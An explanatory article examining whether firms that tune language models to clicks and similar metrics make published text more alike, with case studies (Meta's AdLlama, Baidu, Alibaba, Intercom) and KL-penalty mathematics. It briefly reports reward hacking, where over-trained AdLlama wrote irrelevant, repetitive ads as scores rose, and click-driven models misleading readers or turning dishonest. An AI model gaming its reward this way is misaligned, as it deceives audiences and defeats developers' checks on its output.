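# Cultural homogenization when many organisations tune AI models to similar outcome metrics

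## The claim and the terms it needs

Cultural homogenization is a loss of variety in what a society writes, makes and thinks. Researchers have linked it to global communication technology and, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, to large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and writing tools. A narrower worry concerns companies, which increasingly adjust these models to produce text that gets more clicks, sales or good ratings. If many companies do this separately but use similar measures of success, published writing might become more alike without anyone planning it.

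Suppose three unrelated shops sell hiking boots, kettles and garden chairs respectively. Each uses a language model to write its product descriptions and keeps adjusting the model until shoppers click more often. A year later, all three shops' descriptions open with a one-line promise, continue with five bullet points and close with questions and answers. Have their texts converged?

It is too early to tell whether the shops have converged, because the three sites may have looked like that before, or every shop on the web may have moved the same way that year, with or without AI. To show convergence, someone would have to find that the shops' texts differ less from one another than they did before, and that the drop is bigger than among similar shops that left their texts alone. The matched baseline is the similarity to expect without the suspected cause. Homogenization, in the strict sense,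 is a fall in how much a set of works differ, either over time or relative to a comparison group.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) takes a measure of diversity from ecology. Once works are sorted into kinds, as animals are sorted into species, the effective number of kinds is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each kind's share of the works. If a hundred listings split evenly among five types of opening, the effective number is five. If eighty listings use one type and the other four types have five listings each, all five types are still present, but the effective number drops to about 2.2.

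Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, ran an experiment close to the three-shop case. They had a model rewrite Amazon listings so that AI shopping assistants would rank the products higher, and they searched automatically for the rewriting instructions that worked best. Their worked examples are a phone case, a portable speaker and a pair of insoles, each rewritten under a different set of optimized instructions. All three rewritten listings had a headline, a bulleted list, a passage on use cases and frequently asked questions. But GPT-4.1 wrote all three, the judges were other language models rather than shoppers, and only one seller at a time changed its text.

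### How a model comes to write for clicks

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine those probabilities.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large collection of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished model. The initial phase for the larger model covered about 5.5 trillion tokens. That phase and two shorter stages of further text prediction took roughly 47 of the project's 56 days, on up to 1,024 processors.

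A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a pretrained Meta model continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A model that has had further training gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

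The later training begins with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Reward training comes next. In its classic form, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a text will score. The language model then writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Methods vary. The Olmo team, for example, trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers before using reinforcement learning. Everything after pretraining took the team about nine days. Lambert explains that instruction tuning works token by token and mostly teaches the question-and-answer format, while preference training works on whole responses and mostly shapes style. Reward training is therefore an obvious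 place to look for a common style.

A reward model only estimates what people want, and a language model pushed hard enough will find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore usually charge it for straying from the reference model, the model as it stood before reward training. The training then maximizes

reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities lie. This charge is the KL penalty. A large β holds the model near its starting point; a β close to zero lets the reward decide almost everything.

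Outcome tuning can use this training method with a different source of scores. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a model in its own product or communications, replaces the raters' opinions with an outcome metric, a number that records what an audience did. Businesses call this a key performance indicator (KPI). The standard example is click-through rate: if a thousand people see a listing and thirty click, the rate is 3%. Other examples are sales, retention and satisfaction scores. A cheaper form of outcome tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a prompt that scores better, as Bagga and colleagues did.

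Most of these metrics are proxies for something else. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's ad-writing model on clicks. They treat click-through rate as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. Other firms have the same problem, so businesses with rather different aims could easily end up tuning their models to clicks.

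### The argument

The case that outcome tuning homogenizes culture has five premises:

1. Many deployers tune their models to outcome metrics.
2. What those metrics reward is similar from one deployer to the next.
3. Tuning different models to a similar reward makes their output more alike.
4. Competition and differences between audiences do not undo this.
5. The tuning affects enough of what people read and write to change the culture.

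No study found so far follows the chain from end to end, so the evidence has to come link by link.

Premise 1 has the strongest support. Besides Meta's model, *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu system that writes search-ad descriptions and has served more than 140,000 advertisers since late May 2026. Part of the system's training reward comes from predicted clicks. It is harder to say how many smaller firms do something similar.

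Premise 2 is less secure than it looks, because two firms can measure the same outcome and still reward different texts. Baidu's reward, for example, also gives points for relevant knowledge and for agreement with the advertiser's web page. The text that works can also depend on the product, since a sentence that sells boots may not help sell kettles.

Premise 3 depends on how many kinds of text can score well. If one kind of listing scores higher than all others, tuning should move even very different models toward it. If plain, funny and technical listings all earn the same clicks, each model can settle on the kind closest to what it wrote before tuning, and the KL penalty favours that outcome. Similar rewards would then leave the differences between models largely intact.

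Premise 4 would fail if sameness were bad for business. A shopper who has read ten identical listings may click on the eleventh because it is different, in which case the metric would start to reward variety. Theorists of algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms with shared parts, study when rivals gain from matching one another and when they gain from differing. As for premise 5, product listings are a small part of culture, so the argument works only if a much wider range of text is tuned or if readers carry the habits of tuned text into their own writing.

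If any of these steps fails, the argument fails. Culture could still be losing variety, because texts can also grow alike for reasons unrelated to outcome metrics.

### Three causes, one symptom

If the three shops' listings do converge, there are at least three possible explanations: the shops use the same model, they tune to the same metric, or they sell to people with the same tastes. The last two are easy to confuse. A metric defines which behaviour counts, such as a click or a purchase, while customers' tastes determine which texts prompt that behaviour.

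If people use the same chatbot, untuned to any result, to draft a wedding speech, a hospital leaflet and a council notice, any pet phrases the texts share come from the model, because the audiences want different things. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) gives a mathematical model of the general case, in which writers who share an AI aid can settle on one common norm, whereas personalised aids can leave each writer with their own.

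*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) gives a real case from code submitted to contests on the machine-learning site Kaggle. Programmers often set a random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, and most regard its value as unimportant. Many choose 42, after a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Burtch's fitted trend puts the share of seeded submissions using 42 at about 42% when ChatGPT came out. By May 2026 it was 91.9%. Kaggle contestants share a metric, the contest score, but no contest awards points for picking 42, so the metric is a poor explanation for the rise. The case is complicated because the joke is older than the chatbots and contestants could use assistants from several companies. Still, submissions whose comments looked AI-written used 42 more often, even after Burtch accounted for who wrote them and for which contest.

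Suppose a German hardware shop, a Brazilian bookshop and a Japanese tea seller use models from three different makers and serve customers with little taste in common, but all tune their models to clicks. If all three models begin to leave prices out of listings, the shared metric would be the cause, because readers can click without buying and a missing price gives them a reason to click, whatever their taste. Tuning to completed sales instead might bring the prices back.

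Shared taste can develop without AI or numerical metrics. For example, three shopkeepers in one town write their own signs, and all end up writing short ones because the same customers complain about long ones.

The published experiments only partly separate these causes. Bagga and colleagues started their search from fifteen very different rewriting instructions, including ones that asked for an authoritative tone, a single sentence or a short story. All fifteen ended up giving much the same advice, which was to match the buyer's likely wording, use keywords, make the text easy to scan and stay factual. The shared metric seems to have caused this, but the model could have contributed, because the same one revised the instructions and wrote the listings throughout. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned two models from different makers, Qwen and Llama, to the choices of the same simulated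 buyers, voters and social media users. However, they were studying dishonesty and did not measure whether the two models' texts became more alike.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, kept the model fixed and varied the reward. They asked 400 people to write a short pitch for a digital camera, gave half of them the same AI assistant, and paid bonuses for either originality or technical quality. Among people with the assistant, those paid for originality wrote more varied pitches than those paid for quality, but their pitches were still less varied than those of people writing alone. A smaller experiment with short stories found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The choice of reward can therefore affect how varied people's writing is even when they all use the same model. However, these rewards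 were given to people rather than used to tune the model.

If the shared model is causing the similarity, switching suppliers helps, whereas a problem with the metric calls for changing the metric. If the cause is customers' taste, the shops are giving customers what they like, and it is less clear that anything needs fixing.

### Where sameness can appear

People often use evidence of one kind of sameness to support claims about another. Within-model repetition means that one model gives similar answers each time it receives the same request. Between-model similarity means that different models give similar answers to the same request. A model can repeat itself and still differ from other models, in which case three shops using models from three different suppliers would stay distinct from one another.

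Sameness among authors is also distinct from sameness among model outputs, because people edit. In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, 91% of the participants with AI asked for at least one complete draft. These drafts were strikingly alike, and many opened with the narrator waking up. The stories participants submitted were much more varied, though still somewhat more uniform than those written without AI. Measuring only the drafts would therefore have overestimated how much AI made the submitted stories alike.

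Across the whole body of published work, average similarity depends heavily on the share of text that is tuned. Suppose two human-written listings have an average similarity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, two tuned listings 0.8, and a mixed pair 0.3. If tuned listings make up a share p of the total, the average similarity across all pairs is 0.3 + 0.5p². With a tenth of listings tuned, the average is 0.305, an increase hardly anyone would notice. With half tuned it is 0.425, and with nine tenths 0.705. This calculation leaves out people who pick up the tuned style and write that way unaided, which would raise the figures.

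### Style, ideas and whether it matters

Two texts can be alike in wording but not in content, or the reverse, and Burtch's main finding depends on this distinction. Across 61,565 submissions to 285 contests, the literal code grew more alike after ChatGPT's release, while a measure of the underlying approach showed no significant change. The convergence was strongest in routine details such as variable names and data loading, and did not appear in the choice of machine-learning algorithm. Contests with more AI-written code did show slightly more similar approaches, but this association was about half as large as the one for literal code. Burtch's explanation is that people specify what they care about and leave the rest to the assistant, so only the rest converges. By that reasoning, a shop that chooses its kettles' selling points but has a model write the descriptions risks sounding like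 other shops. If the model chooses the selling points too, the shop also risks making the same claims as other shops.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) gives two reasons to care about either. It argues that groups solve problems better when their members think differently, and that new ideas often come from combining old ones across fields or cultures. For example, Menominee children often grouped animals by shared habitat, while European-American children often grouped them by biological family. Each scheme shows relationships that the other misses. In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, psychology researcher Yalda Daryani says: "Over time, we may all start sounding very alike." Daryani's co-author Morteza Dehghani adds that today's AI text becomes training material for tomorrow's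 models, which could reinforce the pattern.

This argument is stronger for ideas than for bullet points, and some convergence is welcome. Sourati and colleagues grant that AI help can make communication more efficient and friendlier, especially in formal settings. Kettles are easier to compare when every listing gives the capacity in the same place. However, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the collection of stories less diverse. A shop that tracks only its own click-through rate would see an improvement in its own listings but could not see a loss of diversity across shops.

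## How firms train language models on commercial results

AdLlama, the model that writes ad text for businesses on Facebook, is the best-documented case of outcome tuning. Jiang and colleagues describe each step from click data to updated model weights and report a large field trial. But Meta alone tuned the model, which tens of thousands of advertisers then used. The homogenization argument concerns many organisations that tune models separately, and the evidence on them is thinner and more scattered.

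### How Meta turned clicks into training

An advertiser using Meta's Text Generation tool types an ad and receives several rewrites. The advertiser can select up to five texts, edit them or ignore the suggestions, and Facebook then favours the versions that perform best. When the tool launched in November 2023, its model had been trained only to imitate example ads. AdLlama starts from an improved version of that model and adds reward training on clicks, a method Jiang and colleagues call reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

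The click data came from an older feature that let advertisers upload several human-written texts for one ad so that Facebook could test them. The researchers collected pairs of ads with the same picture, title and target audience but different main text. Click rates also depend on the type of business, so keeping everything else the same let the researchers attribute the difference to the wording. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, which left about 7 million pairs.

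From these pairs, the reward model learns to give a score r(x, y) to a text y written for a prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to model contests, turns two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ gets the higher click rate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two texts with equal scores each have a predicted 50% probability of winning, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the texts that won get high probabilities. On pairs outside its training data, Meta's reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes it unreliable for judging any single ad, but a small improvement over guessing can still raise the average result over many ads.

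In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model) − α × length(y)

The first term is the ad's predicted appeal. The second is the KL penalty, which keeps AdLlama close to the imitation-trained model it started from. The third is a penalty for each token, with its size set by α, because the model otherwise tended to write longer and longer ads.

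Even with both penalties, too much training made the ads irrelevant or repetitive while the score kept rising, probably because the language model was exploiting the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. The team therefore released a version saved before the ads got worse. They chose it with the help of a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human ratings. Without these checks, a company could have released a more repetitive model with a better score.

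### What the trial measured

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation-trained model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be negligible or about twice the estimate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, but they did not create more ads.

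Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the ads became more alike. The extra variations do not show whether they did, since twenty versions of an ad can be more alike than five. The trial was well suited to testing this, because both groups used models built on the same Llama 2 base and only one of the models was trained on clicks. If ads in the AdLlama group resembled one another more than ads in the other group did, click training would be the likely cause. Jiang and colleagues list two related matters as unfinished: a possible trade-off between performance and creativity, and the diversity of the ads that Facebook users see.

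The trial's advertisers ranged from restaurants and travel firms to healthcare companies, and one reward model scored the text for all of them. AdLlama is therefore closer to algorithmic monoculture than to separate tuning. If the advertisers' ads converged, it would be hard to tell whether the shared model or the shared metric was the cause. AdLlama had a single round of training on click data, all of it from human-written ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest training on the results of AI-written ads as well, in which case later versions would learn from ads that earlier versions had shaped.

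### Firms that tune on their own results

Marketing emails suit this kind of training because many firms already run A/B tests on them. A firm splits its mailing list at random, sends each half a different subject line and compares the results. Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra trained language models on the outcomes of such tests. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) reports that the trained models' subject lines got higher click-through rates than human-written ones.

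In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) used live tests to tune product titles for Alibaba's shopping business. Shoppers saw either the human-written title or one of several AI-written ones, and each AI title that won became the preferred half of a training pair. A first model trained on 50,000 such pairs beat the human titles only 42.1% of the time. Most products had too few views, so many of the winning titles had won by chance. The team then gave more weight to large wins and to wins that recurred in a second, identical test. Since late 2024 the resulting titles have brought 1.11% more clicks than the human-written ones.

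The Chinese video app Kuaishou applied outcome tuning to its push notifications. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team filtered past notifications for clicks and viewing time, then trained a model to imitate the successful ones in set styles such as suspense or emotion. A reward model trained on A/B tests picks the best candidate for each video. Click-through rose 14.08% on the notifications the system replaced. The team also tried reinforcement learning but set it aside for now. Names of idols and specific numbers attract clicks, and a model rewarded for clicks could learn to add them even when they didn't match the video.

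Baidu has moved beyond clicks in at least one system. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tuned an ad-writing model to predicted conversions, meaning purchases or whatever other action the advertiser wants. In live use, the share of ad views that led to a conversion rose 9.19% relative to the previous system. For headlines in Baidu's content feed, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a method very like Meta's in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, with 8 million pairs of headlines, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a KL penalty. Unlike Meta's model, Baidu's writes several headlines per item, and a separate system chooses which to show. Clicks rose 2.57%.

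Both Baidu teams added a reward for variety because they expected a model tuned to a single score to settle on a few stock phrases. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that after standard training on headline A/B tests, the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, and the vocabulary narrowed. In closely related work on headlines from the US site Upworthy, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. These results concern repetition within a single model, and a model tuned to a bank's customers might overuse a different word.

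### Tuning customer support

Support departments measure success differently. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, counts the queries Fin resolves and has tied its own revenue to that number. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained its model, Apex, with reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. When Intercom switched Fin to Apex, one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75%, but Intercom chose which customer to mention, so this is weak evidence of the typical gain.

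Like AdLlama, Fin has a wide reach. Intercom says more than 7,000 support teams use it. The models are trained on past Fin conversations, except those of certain customers. The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) reports that Intercom has since begun selling access to Apex itself, so other companies can build products on a model already tuned to resolutions. A bank and a games company could then answer complaints similarly without either having tuned anything.

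### Choosing prompts and models by A/B test

A firm can also test different prompts without changing the model's weights. It writes two prompts, uses each with a random half of its customers, keeps the one with the better results and repeats. The Brazilian bank Nubank works roughly this way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, 2026) describes a process in which staff revise the prompts, language models grade the resulting conversations, and live tests check the effect on customers. Gupta reports gains in customer satisfaction across five uses, including card delivery and debt management.

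*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the share of customers who got what they needed without human help was 4.9 percentage points higher with Nubank's card-management agent than with its card-delivery agent. Some of that gap may be due to the agents' different jobs.

Live tests matter because language models don't reliably predict how an audience will respond. In tests on Upworthy headlines, *LOLA* (2024) found that asking a model which version would win could not meaningfully replace an experiment. EMARKETER's *AI can optimize email campaigns* lists platforms that generate and test subject lines for other firms, including Persado, Salesforce Einstein and HubSpot. It also quotes the email consultant Kath Pay, who complains that many tests end too early, reach too few people or count only short-term engagement. If luck decides most winners, repeated testing won't make firms' texts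 more alike, though they could still be alike because the same platform wrote all the candidates.

Firms choose between whole models in the same way. According to OpenAI, Intercom compared GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 in live tests of resolution rates and satisfaction, then moved to the newer model within days. Choosing a model is not outcome tuning in the strict sense, but it is another way that shared metrics can make companies' AI systems more alike. If many companies test models on similar metrics and the same model keeps winning, they will end up using the same one.

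### How common outcome tuning is in 2026

No survey found so far shows how many companies tune language models to outcome metrics, or what share of published text comes from such models. *From What Works to Why It Works* says that firms increasingly train generative AI on A/B tests to produce marketing content, but gives no number. Sudhir calls such training the "standard solution", also without a count. The company papers are also a skewed sample, because companies are more likely to publish successful projects than failures.

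The available numbers, such as Baidu's 140,000 advertisers and Fin's 7,000 support teams, show how widely the tools are used. About a quarter of the advertisers in Meta's trial had already made an ad with the tool's first model in the few months after launch. That model was not trained on clicks, so the figure shows how quickly advertisers adopted AI text, not how much of the text came from a tuned model.

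Small firms often have too little data to tune models on their own, which is one reason to expect a few large tuners with many clients. By the standard sample-size formula, a firm must show each version of a message about 120,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in click-through rate from 3.1% to 3.3%. A shop with a few thousand subscribers cannot do that for one pair of subject lines, let alone for the thousands of pairs that training needs. It can pool results over many emails or look for bigger effects, but it is easier to buy a tool from a platform that has already done the tuning.

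A small firm may also gain little from tuning. Chicago Booth's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* describes three trials that Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu ran with the online wine shop Wine Access, whose newsletter has 27,500 subscribers. In two trials, a model trained on five years of the shop's best-performing emails earned about as much profit as the shop's own writers. In the third, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude a simple prompt, and it significantly beat the writers. The trials suggest that a shop can get good results without tuning, but they didn't compare the two AI approaches directly, so they can't show that tuning was useless. More capable general models weaken the case for tuning further.

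However, tuning can save money, because a small tuned model can replace a large rented one. According to the podcast Chain of Thought, Intercom did this for a summarization task that had cost $250,000 a month and saved almost all of that money. Its replacement was a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of openly available models. Alibaba, Baidu and Kuaishou also tuned Qwen models in the projects above. Firms that tune separately on their own data may therefore start from closely related models, which makes it harder to attribute any later resemblance to the metric.

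Some language models tuned on outcomes are not used to write text. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a Qwen model that is retrained every month on the previous month's sales and ranks potential customers for a sales team. A survey that counted every language model trained on commercial results would therefore overstate the pressure on writing.

Premise 1 therefore holds in a modified form. Large platforms tune models to outcomes, and very many organisations use what those models write. It is unknown whether many organisations also tune their own models.

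### Does a click reward the same thing everywhere?

Premise 2 holds that outcome metrics reward similar text from one firm to the next. The published systems give some reason for doubt, since several combine the commercial outcome with other goals:

| Text | Commercial outcome | What else affects training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook ads | Clicks | Shorter text | Jiang and colleagues |
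| Alibaba product titles | Clicks compared with the human-written title | Size and reliability of the win | Chen, Ren and colleagues |
| Baidu feed headlines | Clicks | Length, accuracy, distance from the editor's headline, variety | Chen, Cheng and colleagues |
| Baidu search-ad descriptions | Clicks | Relevant knowledge, agreement with the advertiser's page | Wei and colleagues |
| Baidu ad text | Conversions | Length, format, relevance, accuracy, compliance, few stock phrases | Wang and colleagues |

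Three of these systems belong to one company, but their rewards differ. Only some of the additions to these rewards favour variety. A fixed format makes ads more uniform, whereas requiring an ad to agree with the advertiser's page ties it to facts that rivals may not share. The reward can also change over time, because Baidu retrains the click predictor for its search-ad descriptions every day to follow users' preferences.

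Clicks also depend on who is looking and when. Loghmani imagines a model trained on old Airbnb listings. Titles with the word "affordable" may have done well because cheap rooms attract more bookings, and a model that misses this could describe a luxury villa as affordable. To test for this kind of error, Loghmani took answers from a question-and-answer site where Monday's posts got higher scores, apparently because more people visited early in the week, and added "Happy Monday!" to the Monday answers. A model trained to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its own. Training on which answers scored higher raised that to 21.2%.

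Meta's pairs guard against this error because the two ads differ only in text. A company that has only old sales records lacks this protection, and its model may learn accidental patterns in them. These patterns differ between firms, so careless tuning could even make their texts less alike, although patterns that many firms share, such as a Christmas rush, would have the opposite effect.

The same metric can also favour different models within a single company, depending on the type of customer complaint. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service model for food delivery and compares its customer satisfaction scores with those of the existing model. In one period, the new model scored 5.87 points higher on complaints about food quality and 4.33 points higher on late delivery, but 3.29 points lower on refunds. There were few ratings for each type of complaint, so the differences are only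 suggestive. If they are real, a reply that satisfies a customer complaining about food may not satisfy one seeking a refund, and two firms with different mixes of complaints would tune their models toward different replies.

Whether firms tune to a quick metric or a slow one also matters. In three experiments with a video game company, *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) found that AI-revised emails raised open rates by up to 22% and click rates by up to 20%, while the effects on long-term retention varied. Firms that tune to open rates because the results arrive quickly may therefore share a target they would not have chosen based on their real aims, such as keeping customers.

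Testing on a language model instead of a real audience could have a similar effect. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* compared the models' predictions with the results of Upworthy's experiments and found them biased as well as noisy. Unlike random errors, a shared bias pushes firms in the same direction, even when their customers have little in common.

Premise 2 would be fairly easy to test directly. A wine shop and a bank could each train a reward model on their own email tests, then use it to predict the winners of the other's tests. If accuracy barely fell, much the same writing would be earning clicks in both businesses. If it fell to 50%, no better than guessing, the two firms' metrics would have little in common, even though both count clicks. No study found so far reports such a test.

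## What a shared reward does to different models

Suppose a wine shop and a bank ran that test and found that much the same writing earns clicks for both. Under premise 3, tuning would then make their models' output more alike. That depends on how hard the firms tune and where their models start, and the mathematics of reward training is simple enough that we can work out how.

### What training with a KL penalty aims for

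Take a single prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model answers with text y, and π(y) the probability that the tuned model does. Training looks for the π that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. AdLlama's objective has the same form if the charge for length counts as part of r. One distribution beats all others:

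π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that nothing does better, rearrange the formula to give the reward, r(y) = β ln[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z, and substitute that into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

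In words, training multiplies each text's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A text that the reference model never writes stays at zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, put the same result as a comparison between two texts:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

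How much tuning changes the odds of one text over another depends only on the gap between their rewards and on β. A reward 0.3 higher multiplies a text's odds by 1.35 at β = 1 and by 20 at β = 0.1.

### Two firms and three styles

Two firms' models can each describe a kettle in a plain (A), funny (B) or technical (C) style. Before tuning, the first firm's model uses these styles with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second firm's model uses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The total variation distance between the models is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. It is 0 when the models use the same mix of styles and 1 when they have no style in common, and here it is 0.50.

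Both audiences slightly prefer funny listings, so the rewards are 1.0, 1.3 and 1.0. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.3 means a funny listing beats a plain one 57% of the time.

With β = 1, tuning changes little. Each firm's share of funny listings rises from 30% to 37%, and the distance falls to about 0.45. With β = 0.1, the audiences' mild shared preference makes two quite different firms nearly identical: both write funny listings about 90% of the time, and the distance falls to 0.07.

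If the audiences have no preference, all three rewards are equal, every style gets the same multiplier, and the distance stays at 0.50 however small β is. If the second firm's audience instead prefers technical listings, with rewards of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3, the distance at β = 0.1 rises to about 0.95, because the second firm now writes technical listings 97% of the time while the first still writes funny ones. The same training method and penalty can therefore make firms more or less alike, depending on whether their audiences reward the same thing, so premise 3 depends on premise 2.

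Even models that converge keep some of their original differences. When the first firm's model doesn't write a funny listing, which is 10% of the time, it still chooses plain over technical six times out of seven, and the second firm's model does the reverse. Differences within a style also persist, because any two funny kettle listings that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. Two firms' models could both write funny listings with different jokes. By this reasoning, tuning makes texts alike only in features that affect the score.

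### When the reward is wrong

Firms have to estimate rewards, and strong tuning magnifies their errors just as it does real tastes. In the earlier case where both audiences prefer funny listings, if the second firm's reward model overrates technical listings by 0.4, strong tuning (β = 0.1) leads that firm to write technical listings 84% of the time. Its distance from the first firm is then 0.83 instead of 0.07. With weaker tuning (β = 1), the same error raises the distance only from 0.45 to 0.55.

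Separate mistakes like this one work against homogenization. They should matter most for firms with little data, whose A/B tests often pick winners by chance.

Mistakes that firms' reward models share make the firms' text more alike. Many reward models favour longer text. Suppose one firm's audience wants funny listings and the other's wants technical ones, but both firms use a reward model that adds 0.6 to plain listings because they are the longest. At β = 0.1, the first firm writes plain listings 98% of the time and the second 77%, although neither audience prefers them, and the distance between the firms is 0.23 instead of 0.95. This could happen if firms buy the same reward model, or test their text on the same language model instead of on customers.

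Rewarding familiar text can make the firms' models more or less alike, depending on how familiarity is measured. Suppose the audiences have no preference, but each firm's reward model gives a bonus of β times the logarithm of the text's probability under that firm's own reference model. The bonus squares the starting probabilities before rescaling, which exaggerates each model's existing tendencies and raises the distance between the models from 0.50 to 0.76. If both reward models instead measure familiarity against the same body of text, 80% of it funny and 10% each plain and technical, the distance falls to 0.16.

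### Narrowing within one model

Reward training often makes a single model less varied, but this alone doesn't show that different models are converging. GX-Chen and colleagues trace the narrowing to the training objective. They call a distribution multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and they show that under common training settings the optimal distribution has only one peak. Even flawless training with unlimited computing power would therefore produce a repetitive model.

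They identify two ways this happens. One is a small β combined with unequal rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. The other is when several answers earn the same reward, as correct answers to a maths problem usually do. The optimum then keeps those answers in their original proportions, so one that started out rare stays rare relative to the common ones, and lowering β doesn't help.

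In one simulation, the more likely of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and the less likely one had a reward of 1.0. The formula predicted that the optimum would switch from favouring the more likely answer to favouring the higher-reward one at β = 0.132. In the simulation, the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

Two firms' models converge if rewards are unequal, β is small and the firms' audiences agree. When rewards are equal, each firm's model keeps its own habits. Either case produces repetition within a single model, so someone who studied only one firm's model could not tell which was happening.

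*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing to the direction in which training measures the KL divergence. The usual version, reverse KL, has a reputation for settling on one peak of a target and ignoring the others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this reputation comes from fitting simple shapes, such as a single bell curve, to a target with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both, provided the target has two. Lambert argues from the same property of reverse KL that reward training can change one part of a model's behaviour and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. That argument is about forgetting and is compatible with narrowing, since a model could keep all its knowledge of chemistry and French and still open every kettle listing with the same joke.

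#### Training without a penalty

Some developers leave out the KL penalty, and two groups have proved what then happens in simplified settings. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, consider a model that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. If the training steps are small enough, both REINFORCE and GRPO, two standard algorithms, lead the model to choose the same good option every time. Which option it settles on depends on chance, because each time the model happens to pick an option and earns a reward, it becomes more likely to pick that option again. They also prove that under REINFORCE with a KL penalty, the good options keep their starting proportions, as the formula predicts.

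Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a model that learns to find routes through a network, in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They also trained a very small language model on a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, then kept losing variety until it gave only one route for each pair of points, although other routes were just as good. With the penalty, it kept many routes but made more mistakes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single answer to the goal of maximizing average reward. On that account, the KL penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it, and developers have to set its strength carefully.

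Different models can still end up in different places. Suppose both firms train without a penalty on audiences that like all three styles equally and, for simplicity, that each style's chance of taking over a model equals its starting share in that model. The two models then settle on the same style 21% of the time (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6). The other 79% of the time, each model produces only one style, and it is a different style for each firm.

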